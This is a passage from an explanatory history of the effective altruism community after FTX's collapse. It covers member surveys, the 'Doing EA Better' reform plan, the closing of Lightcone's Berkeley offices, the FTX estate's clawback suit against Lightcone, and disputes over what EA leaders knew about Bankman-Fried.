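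A smaller follow-up survey, with 398 respondents, partly supports this. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, reports average satisfaction of 6.77 around the start of 2024, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. It also gives a reason to be wary of remembered scores. People who answered both surveys had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 in late 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. That error is about as large as the headline fall of 0.54, which also relied on memory, though of only a month or two earlier. The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but the fall itself was probably real, because ratings in the main survey also dropped as responses came in after the collapse, among both more and less engaged members.

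### Activity after the collapse

In October 2023, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* tried to assess the damage from people's behavior rather than their survey answers. It used public data on the movement's newsletter, websites, donations, pledges and courses, and found that most of these measures worsened at about the time of the bankruptcy.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
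|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Average gain of 289 a month from June 2020 | Average loss of 153 a month to September 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, which pools gifts and makes grants | Year-on-year growth in every month since 2017 | About 10% below the previous year in early 2023, about 20% below by September |
| New pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away a share of their income | 2022 as the baseline | About 70% lower in 2023 |
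| Logged-in EA Forum users | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Flat in the year to August 2023 |
| Visits to the "intro to EA" web page | Broadly stable since 2017 | Lowest since records began in 2017 |

The timing is the best evidence that FTX caused these changes. December usually brought EA Funds 36 per cent more donors than November, but in 2022 the rise was 6 per cent. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, found in its daily figures that new pledgers and donors fell sharply in mid-November. He agreed that FTX had done more harm than people in the movement commonly recognised, but thought the post overstated the harm.

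Freeman explained that pledges fell partly because the board of Effective Ventures, which was legally responsible for Giving What We Can, had told it to pause its campaigns during the season when people give most. The pause was a legal response to the FTX crisis, but many of the people who did not pledge may not have heard an appeal, rather than lost faith. Freeman also blamed the fall in technology and crypto markets, which had been reducing large gifts since early 2022.

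The comparison year was also unusual. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had a large publicity campaign in the second half of 2022, and a member of 80,000 Hours' outreach team argued that much of the later decline was a return to normal growth. 80,000 Hours' own figures dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. However, it had the largest outreach team of any EA organisation, and its marketing spending strongly affected those figures. The post's author replied that a return to normal should have slowed growth gradually, whereas the newsletter went straight from gains to losses. Another reader added that public interest in AI risk had surged in 2023, so flat numbers meant the movement was missing growth it should have had.

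Several of the measures also overlap. People often signed up for the newsletter through the introductory page, so sign-ups were bound to fall when visits to that page fell. Those visits may have started declining in February 2022, months before the collapse, but the data for that spring are too faulty to be sure. The author had only a total for pledges from April to September 2023, which was 131, and spread it evenly over the six months, so the series could not have shown a recovery during that period.

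The October post makes a strong case that the movement stopped growing after FTX failed, but it leaves open how much disillusionment contributed. It asks organisations for data that might settle the question, such as whether the newsletter was losing old readers or failing to attract new ones. Surveys of outsiders suggest that lost public reputation was not the main cause, at least at first. Among 233 university students who had come across EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The damage was mostly among people who already knew the movement well, and Freeman noticed that its most engaged supporters had become less willing to promote it.

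### *Doing EA Better*

In January 2023, ConcernedEAs, a group of about ten people, published the most ambitious plan for reform, *Doing EA Better*, which ran to more than 20,000 words. Most of the group worked on existential risk. They had begun discussing the plan the previous summer and had written most of it before FTX failed. They thought the collapse had made their case much stronger.

"Doing EA Better" argued that EA tried to reason well by training clever individuals to correct their own biases, when research on collective intelligence suggests that a group's makeup and habits matter more. It described the movement as too deferential and too uniform, with a typical member who was a white man in his twenties or thirties and had studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. Employers and funders said they wanted "value-aligned" people, but according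 to the post, in practice this meant people who accepted a whole package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and a habit of quantifying everything. The post argued that the movement had therefore ignored fields with decades of relevant experience, such as disaster risk, where specialists had long ago shifted their attention from predicting particular hazards to making societies less vulnerable to all of them.

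"Doing EA Better" argued that the EA movement rewarded shallow critiques but dismissed deep ones as badly reasoned or bad for its image. A shallow critique suggests an adjustment within the accepted framework, such as rating one charity 12 per cent higher. A deep critique suggests that something fundamental is wrong, or that a prominent person is, often in an outsider's language.

They thought money was the main reason people kept deep criticism to themselves. The few grantmakers in existential risk were often friends or former colleagues of the people they funded, so a critic who upset one might lose the support of the rest. Their main example was *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised EA's approach to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp said senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Conflicts of interest were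 a related worry. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, disclosed that several grants had gone to housemates and friends of the people awarding them.

The movement had no official leader, but the authors thought a handful of people made its biggest decisions in private. They pointed to MacAskill's attempt in 2022 to connect Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk about buying Twitter. A deal could have used up much of the money the movement was counting on, and the movement's members had no say.

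The authors attached deadlines to many of their proposals, which makes it easier to check what became of them.

| Deadline | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Give every EA Forum user an equal vote, instead of more weight to users with high karma |
| July 2023 | Publish funding sources, decision-making structures and lists of donors to refuse; protect whistleblowers; hold an open conference or assembly on reform |
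| January 2024 | Start regular independent audits; let members change organisations' constitutions; study the case for an ombudsman |
| January 2026 | Split the large funders into smaller independent ones; put organisations' strategy, funding and hiring policy under democratic control |
| January 2028 | Halve each organisation's reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires; make grant decisions collectively |
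| No deadline | Elect leaders and allow members to recall them; report conflicts of interest in detail |

The proposal for grants, borrowed from Cremer, would start with small pots of money in a low-risk area. Different pots would test different methods, including assemblies of randomly chosen members, with experts advising and a period of public debate before each vote.

### Objections to the plan

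John Halstead, a researcher at an EA organisation who had written at length on climate risk, gave one of the fullest replies. He agreed that the movement had managed its relationship with FTX badly and needed better protection against rich donors setting its direction. But he thought people were using the collapse to push for unrelated changes. The authors answered that they had held these views long before FTX failed. They were therefore not being opportunistic, but they also had not designed most of their reforms around what had gone wrong. The proposal most relevant to the failure, that funders look harder at where donors' money came from, got much less attention than the proposals for democracy.

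*Doing EA Better* had also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that people who failed to foresee the collapse of their own fund were unlikely to be good at predicting human extinction. Halstead called this "daft", because studying pandemics or AI takes different skills from judging whether a crypto company is sound. Others defended a milder claim, that such a large mistake about something so close to the movement should lower confidence in its general competence. One commenter noted that the Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas and that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's businesses. This suggests that many people outside the fund's staff had also overlooked the risk.

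Halstead's strongest objection was to democratic control. If members of the movement decided how Open Philanthropy spent its money, they would control about $10 billion, and somebody would have to decide who counted as a member. He expected that people with no interest in EA would demand a vote, and that funding for work on pandemics, AI and farm animals would fall close to zero. Replying to him and to Moskovitz, ConcernedEAs conceded that organised groups might try to capture the vote. They suggested limiting it to people who had kept a giving pledge for some time, worked at an EA organisation or taken an active part in its conferences. They argued that random selection would also help, since few people would spend years pretending to be effective altruists for a small chance of a seat on one panel.

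Restricting who can vote deals with the risk of many strangers voting but creates another problem. *Doing EA Better* complained that a very small group controlled admission to the main EA conference and that employers hired people who shared the accepted views. If jobs and conference places decided who could vote, the people whose power the authors wanted to check would help choose the electorate. A test based on donations would avoid this but favour the well paid. The plan also depended on donors agreeing to hand over decisions about their own money, and the authors accepted that little could change without the consent of those in power.

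Halstead argued that the research on diversity was politically charged and its findings mixed, and ConcernedEAs withdrew their claim that diversity helps along "essentially all dimensions". They still maintained that critics of EA suffer for it. Prominent funders had said they valued pluralism and that applicants should feel free to give their real opinions. ConcernedEAs believed the funders meant it but did not trust the promise, because they saw few deep critics receiving grants. Halstead replied that EA was unusually open to criticism and that he had been rewarded for arguing that most of its spending was far from the best available.

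ConcernedEAs answered that Halstead was a well-known insider, and that there are few examples of punished critics because frightened critics stay silent. That is plausible, and some commenters admitted they had kept quiet for fear of losing funding. But it makes the claim hard to test, since few critics would be punished whether the movement tolerated criticism or scared critics into silence. It would help to know how grantmakers treated applications from critics compared with those from other people of similar ability, but neither side produced that evidence.

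### From general ideas to a reform project

Another complaint was that the reformers were too vague. Jason (2023), in *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, wrote that when an idea was loosely worded, advocates could ignore its drawbacks and sceptics could attack a caricature of it. Jason also thought it unfair to expect advocates to work out the details without pay, and proposed funding 12 short papers, each setting out one reform with its benefits, drawbacks and likely obstacles. At 17 hours each and $60 an hour, the papers would cost $12,240, or $15,300 with a margin for the unexpected.

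Jason wanted ordinary members to supply much of the money and choose the topics, so that large funders would not decide which limits on their own power deserved study. He also thought donations would show how much members cared better than upvotes, which are free. He offered about $350. One reader thought the plan sounded like setting up a committee to think about the problem. Another preferred a contest and expected plenty of entries even for a modest prize. As an extra incentive, this reader suggested promising to carry out at least part of the winning proposals.

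The main organised effort came from people inside the established organisations. In April 2023, *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) announced a "task force" to sort through ideas for reform and recommend the best. Julia Wise worked on CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about members' conduct, and Ozzie Gooen ran a small research institute. Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy joined them. They said they would not investigate what had happened with FTX.

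In comments on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), readers questioned the project's independence. The community health team was being criticized for its handling of Cotton-Barratt's misconduct, and one commenter asked whether a project led by a member of that team would seriously consider replacing the team. The same commenter worried that an official-sounding name would make people think somebody was already taking care of reform. Wise agreed that the project should not evaluate the team's mistakes, which were being investigated separately. Gooen, who was volunteering about five hours a week, explained that no senior leaders were overseeing the work, and they dropped the name "task force".

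The project finished in November 2023. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) reported that Wise had interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly all the past year's forum posts and comments on reform. It found few "clear wins", because usually some thoughtful people considered an idea promising while others thought it would do more harm than good. The work took about two months of one person's time. That is little time for a movement whose largest funder gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although it is more than the 204 hours of writing in Jason's plan.

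### What became of the proposals

Organisations made the most progress on reforms that let them keep control. The project sent two large organisations advice on the makeup of boards, but both were already reviewing their boards, so the effect of the advice is unclear. Effective Ventures later turned its projects into separate organisations, which spread legal responsibility more widely but did not give members a vote.

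Reform work on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing produced guides that each organisation could choose whether to follow. *2023 project on reforms in EA* lists one on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and another on ways to report concerns, along with lessons from staff at organisations with serious leadership failures. *Doing EA Better* had gone further, proposing compulsory reporting by grantmakers and legal and financial support for whistleblowers.

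Outside scrutiny made less progress. In November 2023, Wise and colleagues still hoped somebody would fund more capacity to investigate suspicious people and organisations. They also wanted shared risk management across the movement, which might have covered vetting donors, and a full inquiry into the movement's links with FTX, which they believed nobody was conducting.

The large funders did not split up by the January 2026 deadline. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was still a single organisation. Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders would clearly help but would be hard to achieve. The movement still depends heavily on a few donors, and the target date for halving that dependence is January 2028.

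The democratic proposals had made the least progress by the end of 2023. The project's summary lists no trials of elected leaders, member votes or collective grantmaking, and none of its guides was devoted to them. *Doing EA Better* had already complained that leaders had rejected even small experiments with little explanation. The deadline for democratic control of organisations passed in January 2026, and the deadline for collective grantmaking is still more than a year away. Before the critics published, the forum had begun to let users vote on whether they agreed with a comment separately from whether they approved of it. But equal voting was up to the forum's managers and was not the subject of any of the project's guides.

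In the survey at the turn of 2024, 46 per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26 per cent disagreed. The question did not specify any reform, so the result does not show that support for the programme in *Doing EA Better* had grown. Respondents who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction mentioned the choice of causes and the quality of leadership more often than scandals, and only 13 per cent of them named FTX as a very important reason.

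## The closing of the Lightcone Offices in March 2023

While reformers in early 2023 wanted to run the community better, an organisation that had done much to build it, Lightcone, asked whether the community should grow at all. Lightcone had opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021. On 26 January 2023 it told users that the office would close, and the last day was 24 March. Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace had made many of the decisions about who could use the office. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), they published the messages in which they had explained the closure to the people who worked there.

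Between 500 and 600 people used the offices, counting guests and people who came only for parties. More than a hundred had more or less permanent access, and three organisations had their main base there. Rent was $70,000 a month, about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork to open quickly and kept putting off a long lease. Food and drink cost another $35,000 a month, contractors $5,000 a month, and staff time about $75,000 a year. The total was roughly $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Lightcone later put it closer to $3 million, because it had rented a second floor for five or six months.

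### Why Habryka and Pace closed them

An office like this makes a community larger and more productive, so Habryka had always assumed that its value depended on the community being "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". In that case, "pouring gas into this existing engine" was among the best things anyone could do, but the same help would speed up the harm if the community was off track. His doubts that it was on track were now strong enough that he could no longer justify the money and effort.

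FTX was one reason. Habryka thought the fraud was unusual in scale but not in its causes, and not far from normal for a community that had a somewhat deceptive relationship to the world and aggressively pursued plans justified by naive consequentialism. He added that he was not confident about the details, and the messages give little direct evidence for such a broad charge. The most concrete example is that several influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments or threaten their authors with moderation. One topic was OpenAI's failure to take very seriously the problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). None of the people who complained had first argued against the posts in public. This is good evidence that some people cared too much about reputation, but that is much less serious than stealing customers' deposits.

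His other reasons concerned AI research, and most of them came from a list he had written in October 2022, before anyone outside FTX knew it was in trouble. He believed a substantial fraction of people in alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. He also found much of their work suspiciously hard to distinguish from work that made AI more capable. He thought researchers had an incentive to blur the two because a project that counted as both won more social credit, especially among effective altruists.

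Habryka's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers had helped develop it to make models do what people want. Habryka guessed that it had instead removed an obstacle to selling AI products, attracted a great deal of investment, and perhaps set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He also feared that it made unsafe systems look safe, so that people would take the underlying problem less seriously. More generally, he thought warnings about powerful AI had mostly excited people about building it. The community's ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better about a world without those companies.

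Habryka had already concluded in his October list that much of the work to expand the alignment field and the EA community might be harmful on balance, along with much of his own work of the past few years. His doubts therefore predated the FTX collapse and were not hindsight, although he wrote that the collapse gave them "a substantial boost". But because he already suspected that the community was doing harm when he read the news about FTX, there is reason for caution about his claim that the fraud was typical.

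Pace also gave more practical reasons. Running two sites took up too much of the team's time, and an office allowed few experiments once people had settled in. He had hoped that users would start ambitious projects together, but few new collaborations had formed except among people who already knew each other well. One person he interviewed often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or trying to work out how the system of rewards worked. CitizenTen had predicted much the same in April 2022. Pace also recalled a visitor who said he was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" and then admitted he knew little about Yudkowsky.

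Pace's account of how he chose members explains why distrust of the community counted against the office in particular. He admitted people whose work Lightcone respected, but also people in good standing in the wider community, such as those with major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Over the final year, he chose members mainly for their good standing. Lightcone was therefore relying on the judgement of funders and institutions, which it had come to doubt.

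One reader asked how an office could contribute to another FTX. Pace answered by describing a capable, charismatic person with terrible ethics who gains good standing, gets into the office, and recruits other talented people who expect to do good. He thought Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried in if the offices had existed when Alameda was starting up. The reader suspected that Bankman-Fried's standing had come from his money. Pace replied that it also came from his years in the community, his veganism and utilitarianism, and the respected effective altruists who had agreed to work with him. Alameda's early history supports Pace's reply, since a former CEA staff member co-founded the company.

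### Anthropic's leaders and FTX's

Until then, most discussion of FTX had been about donors, fraud and how charities were run. Habryka's messages extended the discussion to the AI companies. He summed up Anthropic's plan as "we are the good guys": the company would do a lot of research to make AI more capable, earn a seat at the table by the time AI became really dangerous, and then behave more carefully than its rivals. He did not think the plan was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting the company's leaders, and without that trust Anthropic was, in his view, just another competitor in an arms race. He wrote that he could judge their moral character only marginally better than he could judge that of FTX's leaders.

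This was a statement about Habryka's own ability to judge people. He did not accuse anyone at Anthropic of dishonesty, and the FTX fraud is not evidence of it. But the community had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because he shared its values and talked like a member, and many people trusted Anthropic's founders for similar reasons. If those signs had misled the community so badly once, they were weak support for a strategy that would work only if the founders kept their word under great commercial pressure. The comparison is less useful for deciding how to respond. Someone who cannot tell good leaders from bad ones has reason to want outside checks on a company, but that alone does not show that the world would be better off without the company.

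Pace went further and named Anthropic alongside FTX, OpenAI, CEA and MacAskill's career as a public intellectual. These major projects drew on the community's resources but did not seem to him to be built on integrity, truth-seeking and reducing existential risk. He complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received far more money and talent than anyone else in the field but had barely explained his views on alignment.

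### Objections and answers

One reader was startled that a post about closing offices contained, almost in passing, the claim that the EA and rationalist communities might be doing great harm overall. A team member replied that they were still working through their thoughts and had not felt ready to publish a settled position. In many other replies, people tested particular steps in the argument.

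A commenter named Thomas disputed the claim about research done for show. He guessed that it described 10 to 20 per cent of the field, and that most people were trying to make progress. Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category, though he thought the researchers meant well. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher there, agreed that a fair amount of his own work was meant to persuade people that the problem was real, and said this work was worth doing. But he called Habryka's estimate "pretty wild" and listed a range of direct research by his colleagues. Habryka said he had based the estimate on what Shah had told him, which surprised Shah.

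The disagreement was partly about whom to count. Another reader suspected that Thomas had left out most of Anthropic's capabilities staff and many recipients of small grants, while Habryka had included them. Someone else pointed out that persuading colleagues at a lab to take a danger seriously is quite different from polishing the field's image. Habryka's figure looks too high if that kind of persuasion is excluded, and he gave no count of projects or people in his messages to support the figure.

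The argument about the labs also has a gap, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before the offices opened. Whatever the community did to help found them is weak evidence about the effect of giving a researcher a desk in 2023. Habryka needed to show that the offices' users were still speeding up AI, and his best evidence was his guess about human feedback. The size of the older effect was also uncertain. One commenter thought the community had brought powerful AI forward by about five years, while another saw only a 3 per cent chance that it had done so by more than ten.

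Pace had contrasted the projects he distrusted with three he admired, among them MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. A philosopher who had been at Oxford in the movement's early days objected that if spreading worry about AI had mainly sped up its development, those groups deserved much of the blame, since they had done a lot of the spreading. CEA and MacAskill had at least also supported work on global poverty and farm animals, which the philosopher thought had plainly done good. This objection is a serious problem for Pace's list, but less so for Habryka, who had included his own work among the things that might have done harm.

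Other readers thought Lightcone could have kept the office and been choosier about who used it. Pace replied that the office had been meant to serve the whole community, and that Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to that community. He regularly made an effort to welcome people from poorly connected countries or organisations, even when their work did not excite him.

Cost might have been a simpler reason to close. One commenter said the office cost $185,000 a month and guessed that without it, 30 full-time workers would each lose a third of their output, equal to ten people's work. The commenter argued that the same money could support 50 new researchers in Europe. The monthly figure is too high because it counts the $75,000 a year for staff time as a monthly cost. The corrected figure is about $116,000, which would support about 31 researchers on the commenter's assumptions,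 still more than the equivalent of ten workers lost by closing.

Pace said that cost had little to do with the decision and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He also doubted that 50 people on stipends would do 50 people's worth of useful work, since free money tends to produce "nothing, noise" or more of what existing incentives already reward. For most of the time the office was open, Pace thought it was worth running and wanted to leave mainly because Lightcone could do something better. Habryka asked whether the office was helping or hurting, and saving on rent would not have fixed any harm it was doing.

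The offices helped some people. One participant in a summer training programme for alignment researchers said that talking to so many others there had more than tripled how fast he learned. Pace interviewed 16 users before the closure and became more hopeful about building such places in future. The closure may have changed little. According to one commenter, the organisations based there raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone.

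Habryka raised one of the best objections himself. Near the end of his October list, he wondered whether he was just unhappy that his social world had become more professional and lost things he liked about it. He noted that people who feel that way often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past. He felt threatened by the growing expectation that alignment researchers have advanced machine learning skills, and he resented how EA recruitment had displaced rationalists in the Bay Area. This weakens the case for his more general impressions of decline, which rested mainly on his own experience, but it doesn't make his claims about AI false.

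### The FTX estate's claim

Lightcone had also taken money from FTX. Habryka put the grants at around $4 million, all received in 2022 and spent mostly on the offices, LessWrong and a related site for technical research. The FTX estate sued to recover the money on 13 May 2024 in the Delaware bankruptcy court, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The defendants included CFAR, Lightcone's legal parent, and two companies with Lightcone's name.

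The estate asked for about $5 million. The extra million was a deposit FTX had paid for Lightcone's purchase of a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit then could not find anyone at FTX to return it to.

Readers of the EA Forum asked why Habryka, who had written so much about the movement's part in the FTX disaster, had not simply returned the grants. He answered that Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of them by the time FTX failed, and that it was in debt for much of 2023. Open Philanthropy had refused his request for money to repay creditors. Lightcone had offered the estate about $700,000, which was most of what it owned but only about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants, and the estate rejected this without a counter-offer.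 He admitted ignoring some of the estate's letters in 2023 on the advice of several lawyers, and now thought this had been "kind of a mistake".

Other recipients paid back more. *Habryka's quick takes* reports that Effective Ventures' American charity agreed to return everything it received from FTX in 2022, a total of $22.5 million. BERI, a Berkeley charity that supports work on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds. But Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was funding Effective Ventures' repayment. If so, comparing Effective Ventures with Lightcone would be a poor test of either group's honesty.

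Habryka thought that American bankruptcy law treats charities too harshly, and suggested that the protection Congress gave to individuals' donations in 1998 should also cover gifts by companies. A commenter replied that this protection does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter added that Lightcone had at least got some useful work out of the grants, whereas the customers whose money FTX took had got nothing from them.

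The two sides had settled by the time Lightcone appealed for donations in late 2024. Lightcone gave back around half of what it had received and spent a further 15 per cent of that amount on lawyers. Jaan Tallinn, one of its main funders, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement. In return, he would withhold half of any grants later recommended for Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million.

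### Lighthaven and Habryka's later view

Lightcone had first planned to move the offices into the Rose Garden Inn, which it bought for $16.5 million with a loan from Tallinn. After closing the offices, it kept the hotel, renovated it, and opened it as a conference campus called Lighthaven. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka later thought that without FTX nobody would have been willing to take the risk of funding the project.

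In early 2025, a reader commenting on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked how in-person space could have been potentially harmful in 2023 and a priority two years later. Lightcone replied that Lighthaven mostly charges its users, which makes relationships less "weird and sycophantic", and that it gives long-term space only to a small group whom Lightcone feels good about supporting. Lighthaven also brings in more people from outside the community. The team regretted investing in that particular community but had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant.

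| | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Daily workspace | Conferences and residential programmes |
| People with long-term access | More than 100 | About 10 to 20 |
| Who paid | Donors | Mostly users, with donors covering the gap |
| Yearly cost | About $1.4 million, more with a second floor | About $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in loan interest |
| Yearly income from users | None | About $3.2 million in 2025 |

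These changes address the complaint about indiscriminate growth better than they address the worry about speeding up AI. Renting out a venue also helps groups its owners did not choose. One critic urged people not to donate to Lightcone partly because Lighthaven had hosted an event at which Sam Altman spoke.

Lightcone kept building the community. In 2025 more than 600 people came to its annual festival for bloggers, and 41 writers paid to spend November at Lighthaven publishing a post every day. It also made the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

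Habryka has kept much of his doubt. In late 2024 he wrote that his wider social circle had probably done about as much harm as good, "with unclear overall sign", but claimed that Lightcone had added to the good and reduced the harm. A year later, in his appeal for 2026, he thought Lightcone had changed how the world was dealing with advanced AI "probably for the better", though it still wasn't obvious to him that spreading its ideas had helped. In 2023 this uncertainty had led him to stop supporting the community so broadly. By the end of 2025 he was asking its members to keep Lightcone open, and warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

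## The demand for an independent investigation, 2023 to 2024

For about a year and a half after FTX failed, Habryka tried to persuade leaders of the EA movement to investigate how they had dealt with Bankman-Fried. Former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had complained about him to several of those leaders as early as 2018. Much of the argument over an investigation was about what the leaders had heard and what they had done about it.

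### What leaders had been told

Alameda started in late 2017 with staff and money from the movement. Within months, its managers could not say how much money it had. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of all its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated its own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool". TIME published her account in March 2023 in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, which draws on interviews with seven people and on documents from the period.

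In April 2018, Mac Aulay and the other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he refused. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused, and the four other managers left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

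Four people who knew of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his business ethics and his relationships with subordinates. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board. One wrote that they had raised doubts about his trustworthiness with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor".

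None of the people who complained foresaw a fraud like FTX's. Ben West, who had worked at Alameda, pointed out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that staff who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of FTX's improper relationship with Alameda. But they had complained about lies to investors and money that nobody could account for, and both were later part of the FTX fraud.

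In *Personal reflections on FTX*, published in April 2024, MacAskill wrote that people who left Alameda had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing conflict and uninterested in management, and had expected the firm to fail. When Alameda and FTX became worth billions, MacAskill thought that these critics had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics seemed to agree, as people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX in 2022. One wrote in a private document that they had "conceded epistemic defeat".

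This helps explain why the warnings had lost their force by 2022, but a firm's profits are a poor guide to its founder's honesty. One commenter added that the critics' return was weak evidence, because anyone who kept away from FTX also kept away from its money. Another had estimated the yearly risk that customers would lose money, mainly through hacks or bad investments, at 10 per cent in November 2021 and 5 per cent the following March. This commenter had described several worries about FTX's recklessness to someone who later forgot most of them.

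Another warning came in July 2022, four months before the collapse. According to the New Yorker, a member of a private Slack channel for the movement's leaders passed on a remark by a government official who had been investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The member warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was closely tied to EA and might get "much, much worse". Someone on the channel told the magazine that the message got "surprisingly little engagement", mostly thanks. MacAskill did not recall seeing it. The message was second-hand and mainly about the danger to the movement's image, but it was specific enough to justify asking questions about a man who was then giving the movement tens of millions of dollars.

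*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), an anonymous post from July, collects these reports and compares them with MacAskill's public statements, which differ from the reports on several points.

| Question | Reported by TIME | MacAskill's account |
|---|---|---|
| When did he hear about the Alameda dispute? | People warned him in the weeks before the April 2018 meeting, and again later | He heard about it only afterwards |
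| Did the complaints concern ethics? | Yes, including dishonesty and unscrupulous business conduct | He listed poor management and recklessness, and neither mentioned nor denied complaints about ethics |
| Had he heard about relationships with staff? | People told him repeatedly about inappropriate relationships with subordinates | He heard in 2022 of one relationship with a colleague, and nothing bad about it |
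| Did he threaten Mac Aulay? | Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay during the call, said he "basically" did | The talk was heated, but the other person did not think he meant to intimidate them |

It is also unclear what CEA did. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, published days after the bankruptcy, reports that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical conduct at Alameda but took no action. TIME describes a 2019 internal inquiry that MacAskill partly conducted. The two reports may describe the same event. MacAskill's account mentions no inquiry. He wrote that after the dispute he asked an Alameda investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and that the investor saw no need. A CEA employee also suggested that Bankman-Fried step aside, partly because CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. In mid-2019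 CEA decided to start reforming its board, and Bankman-Fried agreed to leave.

The planning document, the emails and the Slack messages are the strongest evidence, and nobody has publicly disputed that the Slack messages exist. They show that some leaders had good reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's honesty. The evidence of how much each leader knew comes largely from anonymous sources and from people's memories of conversations several years earlier. Karnofsky was more forthcoming than most. He acknowledged fairly soon after the collapse that he had heard from unhappy former Alameda staff, and said that some of it "does feel regrettable in hindsight".

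### The Mintz inquiry

When TIME asked about the warnings, MacAskill, Beckstead and a spokesperson for Effective Ventures (EV) declined to answer because an independent investigation was under way. Soon after the collapse, EV had hired the law firm Mintz to conduct it. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led it, wrote that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. The investigation ended in September 2023.

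EV announced the result that December in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023). Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, had known about the fraud. EV did not publish the report. Zachary Robinson, who had become chief executive of its American charity in January 2023, later explained that publishing it could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. He put the legal fees for the investigation and related work at more than $750,000.

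According to Robinson, people at EV wanted the investigation because they needed to prepare for possible lawsuits and show the British charity regulator that they were taking the problem seriously. They also wanted to know whether anyone at EV had done something that should disqualify them from a position of influence. Critics described the inquiry as mainly an assessment of EV's legal exposure. Both descriptions could be accurate. Lawyers checking whether anyone knew of a crime would have read much of the relevant material, but they would not have had to judge whether leaders should have promoted Bankman-Fried after 2018. EV has published no finding on that question.

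The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. His personal lawyers had advised him against speaking right after the collapse, and EV at first required central approval for any public statement about FTX. By March 2023 he felt comfortable speaking and had a post ready. He recalls Mintz saying that if he published the draft, the firm would be close to considering resigning from the investigation. The firm feared that MacAskill's public statements would influence what other witnesses said. EV generally followed the firm's view but could not share its own legal advice with MacAskill, so he found it hard to weigh the downsides of staying silent for himself.

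Protecting witnesses is a good reason to stay silent during interviews, but it explains only about six of the thirteen months between that draft and MacAskill's public account. EV then took until December to settle with the FTX estate. MacAskill was travelling for the next two months, and a podcast host's schedule delayed his planned interviews until March 2024.

Robinson later concluded that EV's restrictions on speech had been too broad. When staff pressed outside lawyers to explain their advice, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary. He thought the policy had seriously damaged the community's understanding of the crisis and its trust in its leaders, but he remained unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake.

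### The British regulator's findings

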